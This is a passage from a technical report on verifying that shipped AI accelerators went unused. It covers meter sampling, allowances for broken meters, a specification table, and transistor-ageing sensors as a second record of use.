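With Rubin GPUs, sampling stops being useful for the lowest threshold. Two of them could do 1.7 × 10²² FLOP in two weeks of 8-bit work, and inspectors would need almost 78,000 readings for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two. They may as well read every chip in the fleet, which is practical only if the readings are automatic.

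These sample sizes are correct only if the meter on every misused chip shows its use. If the owner has falsified the meters on one in five misused chips, the sample needed to detect misuse of 1 per cent of the chips rises from 299 to 373. If the owner has falsified the meters on all of them, no sample is large enough.

Inspectors should choose the 299 chips only after the fleet reaches site B. If they chose at site A, the owner would know which chips to leave unused. Because any chip might be chosen, the inspectors need a first reading from every one. The owner could collect signed first readings automatically and hand them over before the chips leave site A. If the owner can't produce a chosen chip, the inspectors should count it as a failed reading rather than choose another.

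### Broken meters and unexplained rises

If a working chip's meter is broken, its use over the two weeks is unknown. The cautious assumption is that it ran the whole time, which for an H100 means 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Twenty such chips come to 9.6 × 10²¹, just under the draft's monitoring threshold. If the chips are instead assumed to use 8-bit numbers and run at half of peak speed, eight would reach the same total. A claim that the shipment was not used can therefore still be supported if a few meters are broken, but not if a few dozen are, unless other evidence covers those chips.

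An intact seal or a second recorder can supply that evidence. The parties should agree in advance how much either one reduces the assumed use, because afterwards the owner will want it reduced to zero and the other state will want no reduction.

Inspectors can also learn from the number of failures. If one meter in 1,000 fails each year, they should expect about four failures every two weeks in a fleet of 100,000. Forty failures in two weeks would be far too many to be chance and would point to a bad batch, rough handling or tampering.

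When a working meter shows a rise above the allowance, inspectors could proceed as follows:

1. They save the original signed reading and take another with different equipment.
2. They compare the chip's other records, such as its power-ups, energy and driver-loaded time.
3. They ask for the owner's log of tests. An entry that the owner filed before the reading is much stronger evidence than one written afterwards.
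4. They calculate the most work that the unexplained time allows, and add it up across all the chips concerned.
5. They choose a response that fits that total, from a note in the file to keeping the chips off until the owner has explained the rise.

The pattern across chips is often more informative than the size of the rise in any one counter. A single H100 with 96 unexplained hours could have done about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is too little to train a large model, and a forgotten test bench would explain the hours. If 64 chips all show 96 unexplained hours, they could have done 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP in total, and the identical times suggest that they ran together as a cluster.

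A single unexplained rise in a sample should lead to a full count. One bad chip among 299 is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with misuse of up to about 1.6 per cent of the fleet, or 1,600 chips out of 100,000. Koopmanschap and Barten note that their analysis ends when someone detects a violation and does not cover the response. An agreement must specify one, since an owner who expects no response to a discrepancy has little reason to avoid it.

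### A specification for each claim

The table gives a suggested specification for each of the three claims of non-use. The specifications use the draft's thresholds as limits and allow hidden work of up to a tenth of the relevant limit, which leaves room for other gaps in the evidence.

| | Never received power | Had power but did no work | Did too little work to matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main counter | Power-ups | Active clock cycles, covering every computing unit | Active clock cycles, with powered time as a ceiling |
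| Second counter | Powered time, to show how long any session lasted | Powered time and energy | Energy |
| Tick | One power-up | 100 billion active cycles, about a minute of work on an H100 | The same, and one minute for powered time |
| Rounding | Store the power-up before the computing units start | Store each tick before the work it covers | Store each tick before the work it covers |
| Allowance per chip | Zero with a separate supply for the meter; otherwise exactly one power-up for the second reading | The cycles that start-up checks use on sample chips | A tenth of the limit, divided by the number of chips and their peak speed |
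| Readings | Every chip in a shipment | Every chip, read automatically | Every chip, or a sample matched to the limit |
| No valid reading | Treat as powered throughout | Treat as working throughout | Add two weeks of full work to the fleet's total |

The formula for the third allowance is

A = L ÷ (10 × N × P)

where L is the limit in FLOP and A is in seconds. It uses the chip's fastest number format and a utilisation of one, so the owner can't beat it by writing better software. For 1,000 H100s and a limit of 10²² FLOP, the allowance is about eight minutes of work per chip. For 100,000 H100s it would also be eight minutes if the limit were 10²⁴, but only five seconds if it were 10²².

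The allowance is even shorter for newer chips. For 1,000 Rubin GPUs using 4-bit numbers, the limit of 10²² leaves 29 seconds per chip, less than a server normally takes to start. If inspectors had to start the host to read a powered-time counter, the count would exceed 29 seconds on every chip, even those whose owners had complied. The counter on these chips therefore needs its own low-power supply.

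## Chip ageing as a second record of use

Transistors slow down with use, so a chip's wear might confirm or contradict its counter. No software command can reset wear, which makes it attractive as a second record, like the second log that exposed the used Seagate disks. But wear builds up quickly at first and then very slowly, so two weeks of work can leave a clear mark on a new chip and almost none on an old one.

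### Why transistors slow down

A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on one terminal, the gate, lets current flow through a channel. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel. *Transistor Aging* (Keane and Kim, 2011) describes two ways that electric charge builds up in this layer.

Bias temperature instability occurs whenever the gate has a voltage on it, even if no current flows through the channel, and it partly reverses once the voltage is removed. Hot-carrier damage occurs when current flows, because electrons with more energy than average leave the channel and get trapped in the insulator. Both raise the threshold voltage, which is the gate voltage needed to turn the transistor on, so the transistor switches more slowly. Owners rarely notice the slowdown, because manufacturers set clock speeds low enough to allow for years of wear.

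The 2026 paper *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators* reports that ageing has become more significant since the 16- and 14-nanometre generations, which are older than the H100's. In an accelerator, hot-carrier damage occurs when a signal switches between 0 and 1, but bias temperature instability acts while the signal stays at either value, so a powered chip ages even when it does no work.

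A chip's transistors age faster at higher voltages and temperatures, and when they spend more of the time under stress, according to *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). An hour of training in a hot server can therefore cause more wear than an hour of idling in a cool one.

### Measuring wear with two oscillators

Engineers often measure wear with a ring oscillator. This is a loop of inverters, small circuits that turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. With an odd number of inverters, the signal can never settle, so it keeps flipping at a frequency that depends on how fast the transistors switch. Transistors switch more slowly as they age, so the frequency falls.

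Temperature and supply voltage also affect the frequency, which makes ageing harder to measure. Lu and Jenkins (2012) report in *A Built-In BTI Monitor for Long-Term Data Collection in IBM Microprocessors* that a 10-millivolt change in supply voltage shifted the frequency by about 1 per cent in an IBM test chip. They expect normal ageing to change it by only a few per cent in five to ten years.

To measure wear, designers put two matching oscillators side by side on the chip. The stressed oscillator has power whenever the chip does, while the reference oscillator has power only during measurements and hardly ages. Temperature and voltage affect both about equally, so the difference between their speeds mostly reflects wear. If both start at 1,000 megahertz and the stressed one later runs at 990 while the reference still runs at 1,000, the stressed one has slowed by 1 per cent.

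Keane and Kim helped develop a "silicon odometer" at the University of Minnesota. It compares the two oscillators through their beat frequency, the difference between their frequencies. Oscillators running at 1,000 and 990 megahertz beat at 10 megahertz. If the slower one loses another megahertz, its own frequency changes by only 0.1 per cent, but the beat frequency changes by 10 per cent, which a simple circuit can measure. The odometer can detect a frequency change of 0.01 per cent in less than a microsecond. *An All BTI (N-PBTI, N-NBTI, P-PBTI, P-NBTI) Odometer* describes a later 65-nanometre circuit with the same resolution.

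Another version separates damage caused by hot carrier injection from damage caused by bias temperature instability. *An All-In-One Silicon Odometer for Separately Monitoring HCI, BTI, and TDDB* reports measurements from a 65-nanometre test chip with two stressed oscillators, one that aged in both ways and one that aged only through bias temperature instability. In an accelerator, such a pair might help distinguish working time from idle time, provided that the first oscillator switched only when the computing units did.

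### Sensors for recycled chips

Research on wear as evidence of use mostly concerns recycled chips, which dealers remove from old equipment and sell as new. The dealer may have erased every stored record, but the transistors are still slower than when they left the factory.

*Design of On-Chip Lightweight Sensors for Effective Detection of Recycled ICs* (Zhang and Tehranipoor, 2014) reports tests of a pair of oscillators in simulations and on real 90-nanometre chips. The shortest use this design could detect was about a month, according to *Performance Optimization for On-Chip Sensors to Detect Recycled ICs* (Shakya, Guin and colleagues, 2015). *Low-cost on-chip structures for combating die and IC recycling* (Guin, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) describes an improved version that keeps the stressed oscillator's transistors under constant voltage so that they age faster. In 90-nanometre simulations,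 this version could detect three days of use.

Detecting shorter use is hard because tiny manufacturing differences can make one oscillator faster than another from the start, and someone buying a recycled chip doesn't know the original difference. The buyer has to choose how large a difference in speed counts as evidence of use. Lowering that threshold catches more used chips but also rejects more new ones.

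Shakya and colleagues simulated this choice for 1,000 chips on a 90-nanometre process after ten hours of use. With one pair of oscillators per chip and a threshold that accepted 99.9 per cent of new chips, the test missed 75 per cent of the used ones. Giving each chip ten pairs and selecting the most suitable one reduced misses to 7 per cent. When they also adjusted the threshold to the number of pairs, four pairs were enough to cut misses to 0.4 per cent. The extra circuits would take up little room on an accelerator. Ten pairs added 0.14 per cent to the size of a test design with 780,000 logic gates, which is far smaller than an H100.

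An inspector has an easier task than the buyer because the first reading at site A records how far apart the two oscillators already are. Subtracting that reading from the one at site B removes most of the manufacturing variation.

Shakya and colleagues also describe a sensor whose designers report detecting a few seconds of use. It boosts the voltage to speed up ageing, but it takes up much more space, and its accuracy depends heavily on the initial calibration. Because the sensor is built to age quickly, the result also doesn't show how detectable a few seconds of use would be in ordinary transistors.

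Alnuayri, Khursheed and colleagues simulated a different measurement on a newer 22-nanometre process in *Differential Aging Sensor to Detect Recycled ICs using Sub-threshold Leakage Current*. When an oscillator loses power, its remaining charge leaks away. Aged transistors leak less, so the discharge takes longer. After 15 days at 25 °C, the shortest use they simulated, the discharge time had risen by 14.72 per cent, while the oscillator's frequency had fallen by 5 per cent. This is a promising way to make wear easier to detect, but it still needs tests on real chips. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025), a review of methods for making chips last longer, lists manufacturing variation and the need to compensate for it as continuing problems for ageing sensors.

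Zhang and Tehranipoor's second sensor avoids these problems by counting clock cycles, or changes in selected signals, instead of measuring wear. It stores the count in antifuse memory. They report that it can accurately identify even chips used for a very short time. Guin and colleagues recommend antifuses for large digital chips and, for small ones, a simpler fuse version that a buyer can check with a multimeter. Both versions are usage counters and have the usual limits of fuse memory.

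### Five hundred days in IBM servers

The IBM study provides rare data from computers in normal use. Lu and Jenkins put pairs of oscillators in the 45-nanometre chips of IBM's z196 servers, with five monitors on each chip. The servers reported measurements weekly, and the data from customers' systems covered more than 500 days. The reference oscillator in each pair aged very little because it was on only during measurements, which at one a week would total 0.26 seconds in ten years.

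The results fit a simple rule for how the slowdown grows with time:

slowdown = B × tⁿ

Here t is the time under stress, and B depends on the chip, its voltage and its temperature. The exponent n determines how quickly ageing levels off. A physical model gave a predicted n of about 0.16, and a fit to one server's data gave 0.174. A value of 1/6, or about 0.167, lies between the two.

In 50 successive readings, the count from a single oscillator varied by about 0.6 per cent, but the ratio between the two oscillators had a standard deviation of only 0.015 per cent.

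Turning that ratio into hours of use is much less reliable. One server aged faster than another because its voltage was about 80 millivolts higher and it ran about 13 °C hotter. The chips had also aged by an unknown amount during factory tests before their first reading. Lu and Jenkins warn that quite different values of B, n and the earlier ageing can fit the same data.

IBM installed the monitors to check whether its allowance for ageing was about right. The 2026 papers on AI hardware also treat ageing as a reliability problem. Using ageing to check whether shipped accelerators had been used would require similarly long measurements of chips made with the same process, since a 4-nanometre GPU may age differently from a 45-nanometre server chip.

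### What 300 more hours would add

The effect of earlier use is easiest to see with an illustration. Suppose an accelerator's oscillator slows by 3 per cent after two years of continuous use, or 17,520 hours, and the exponent is 1/6. Then

slowdown = 3% × (t ÷ 17,520)^(1/6)

If someone secretly uses a completely new chip for 300 hours of a two-week journey, it slows by

3% × (300 ÷ 17,520)^(1/6) ≈ 1.5%

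A two-year-old chip already has a slowdown of 3 per cent. Another 300 hours bring its total to 17,820 hours and add

3% × (17,820 ÷ 17,520)^(1/6) − 3% ≈ 0.0085 percentage points

The same work therefore leaves a mark about 180 times smaller on the used chip, which is too small for even the silicon odometer to detect at its resolution of 0.01 per cent.

IBM's figures give a similar comparison. If each reading has a standard deviation of 0.015 per cent, the difference between two independent readings has a standard deviation of about 0.021 percentage points. The table compares that uncertainty with the slowdown from 300 hours of use, assuming the same voltage and temperature throughout.

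| Use before the first reading | Slowdown added by 300 hours, in percentage points | Compared with the uncertainty of 0.021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 72 times as large |
| 72 hours | 0.38 | 18 times as large |
| 1,000 hours | 0.083 | 4 times as large |
| 1 year | 0.015 | 0.7 times as large |
| 2 years | 0.0085 | 0.4 times as large |
| 5 years | 0.0040 | 0.2 times as large |

Once a chip has run for about 2,400 hours (100 days), another 300 hours of use leaves a mark smaller than twice the uncertainty. A two-year-old chip would have to run for about nine more weeks to reach that threshold. A chip may also be worn when it leaves the factory. If the manufacturer tests it at raised temperature and voltage, three days of testing can cause as much wear as a much longer period of normal use.

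The exponent matters less than the chip's age. Alnuayri and colleagues simulated frequencies that imply an exponent of about 0.36 between 15 days and three years at 25 °C. Using that value in the illustration would raise the used chip's mark to 0.018 points, which is still less than the uncertainty. The total slowdown matters more than the exponent. Their simulated oscillator slowed by 20.9 per cent in the first two years and by another 2.8 points in the third, when it lost about 0.1 points per 300 hours. IBM's precision would be enough to detect that change if real oscillators aged as fast and nothing else changed between readings.

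Averaging fifty readings at each site would also reduce the uncertainty, to about 0.003 points if their errors were independent, and inspectors could average over all 1,000 chips as well. But averaging doesn't remove an error that affects every reading at one site. When Lu and Jenkins varied the supply voltage by 50 millivolts in either direction, the comparison between oscillators cancelled most of the effect, leaving less than 0.1 per cent. An error half that size would be about six times the mark left on a two-year-old chip, so inspectors would need to control voltage and temperature closely at both sites.

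### Recovery in the crate

Part of the wear disappears while a chip has no power. Keane and Kim write that much of the bias temperature instability lasts only tens of microseconds after the stress ends, so it is gone long before anyone measures a crated chip. The rest recovers more slowly and may still be changing between the two inspections.

In *A Ring-Oscillator-Based Degradation Monitor Concept with Tamper Detection Capability*, Diaz-Fortuny, Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues at imec, a Belgian research institute, measured how much of the slowdown from ageing reverses. Their 28-nanometre chip had 60 pairs of oscillators and normally runs at 0.9 volts. They stressed oscillators for 3,000 seconds at up to 2.4 volts. After 36 hours at room temperature, oscillators that had been switching under the highest voltage had recovered 11 per cent of their lost speed, compared with 19 per cent for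 those that had not been switching.

A chip aged by normal use may recover by a different amount, but even a small recovery would distort the comparison. If a two-year-old chip recovered 1 per cent of its 3 per cent slowdown in the crate, the slowdown would fall by 0.03 percentage points, more than three times what 300 hours of use would add. A sensor that ages faster doesn't solve the problem, because the amount it can recover grows too. With an exponent of 1/6, 300 hours add only about 0.28 per cent to the slowdown a two-year-old sensor already has, however large that slowdown is.

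A chip recovers from some of its ageing while idle, and recovery is fastest at first. A chip that ran for twelve days and then sat idle for two could therefore look much like one that had been idle for all fourteen. This could make it hard for inspectors to detect use by checking whether a chip has recovered less than an idle one would.

Hot-carrier damage is more stable at room temperature, so *A small tamper-resistant anti-recycling IC sensor with a reused I/O interface* proposes a sensor based on it and calls the changes "near-permanent". The imec experiment shows that this stability depends on temperature. Twelve hours at 200 °C removed at least three-quarters of the slowdown in the most heavily stressed oscillators, and after a further 72 hours at 300 °C, only 3 per cent of it remained in those that had been switching. Heat can therefore make a used chip look newer. The experiment used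 small test chips, whereas a finished accelerator also has memory stacks and soldered connections. Common solders melt well below 300 °C, so the 300 °C treatment would probably leave visible damage or destroy the accelerator.

Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues propose a second pair of monitors to detect such heating. The manufacturer deliberately ages this pair before selling the chip and records its slowdown. In normal use, the first pair ages and the second slowly recovers. Strong heating makes the second pair recover much further than it should, so the inspector can tell that the first pair's reading is unreliable. Both pairs must be built into the chip, so this protection can't be added to accelerators already in use.

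The reference oscillator needs protection too, because if it ages along with the stressed one, the difference between them shrinks and the chip again looks less used than it is. The chip's protected start-up circuit should therefore control when the reference runs and sign the measurements, as it would for a counter.

### New chips and used ones

Ageing would be most useful for a shipment of new accelerators, where a resettable counter is the weakest evidence. If an owner reset a chip's counter and then ran the chip until the counter returned to its old total of 200 hours, the extra use in the illustration would add about 0.17 points of slowdown, eight times the uncertainty between two readings.

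Ageing would show much less clearly how long a new chip had worked. If the slowdown grows with time to the power of 1/6, the estimated time depends on the sixth power of the slowdown. An error of 10 per cent in the expected slowdown would then turn 300 hours into anything from about 160 to 530. Temperature alone could cause a larger error. In simulations by Alnuayri and colleagues, an oscillator slowed by 8.06 per cent in 15 days at 75 °C, and by less in a month at 25 °C. An inspector could reasonably ask the owner to explain the wear, but shouldn't accuse the owner of running the chip for a particular number of hours.

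If a chip has already been used for a year or more, two matching ageing readings are very weak evidence that it stayed off between them. The readings could still reveal large discrepancies, such as a counter showing a few hours on a chip with years of wear, or the wear of a new chip sent in place of an old one. A signed chip identity would detect that substitution more reliably.

Inspectors may be able to measure ageing with circuits that existing accelerators already contain. Alnuayri and colleagues note that modern chips include ring oscillators for checking the manufacturing process. To use them, inspectors would need a reference that had stayed off for comparison, and the manufacturer would have to give them access to the readings. Inspectors might also use SRAM, the fast memory inside processors. Each SRAM cell settles at 0 or 1 when it receives power, and wear can change which value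 it tends to settle at. Odom (2025) proposes using these patterns to detect recycled devices without a trusted sample for comparison. But detecting one more fortnight of use is harder than recognising years of it, so this method would need its own tests on accelerators before inspectors relied on it.

For used accelerators, a separate time recorder in the sealed enclosure, such as the DS1682, would be a much better second record than chip ageing. It would typically be wrong by a few hours, while the ageing readings in the illustration couldn't reliably reveal the 300 hours.
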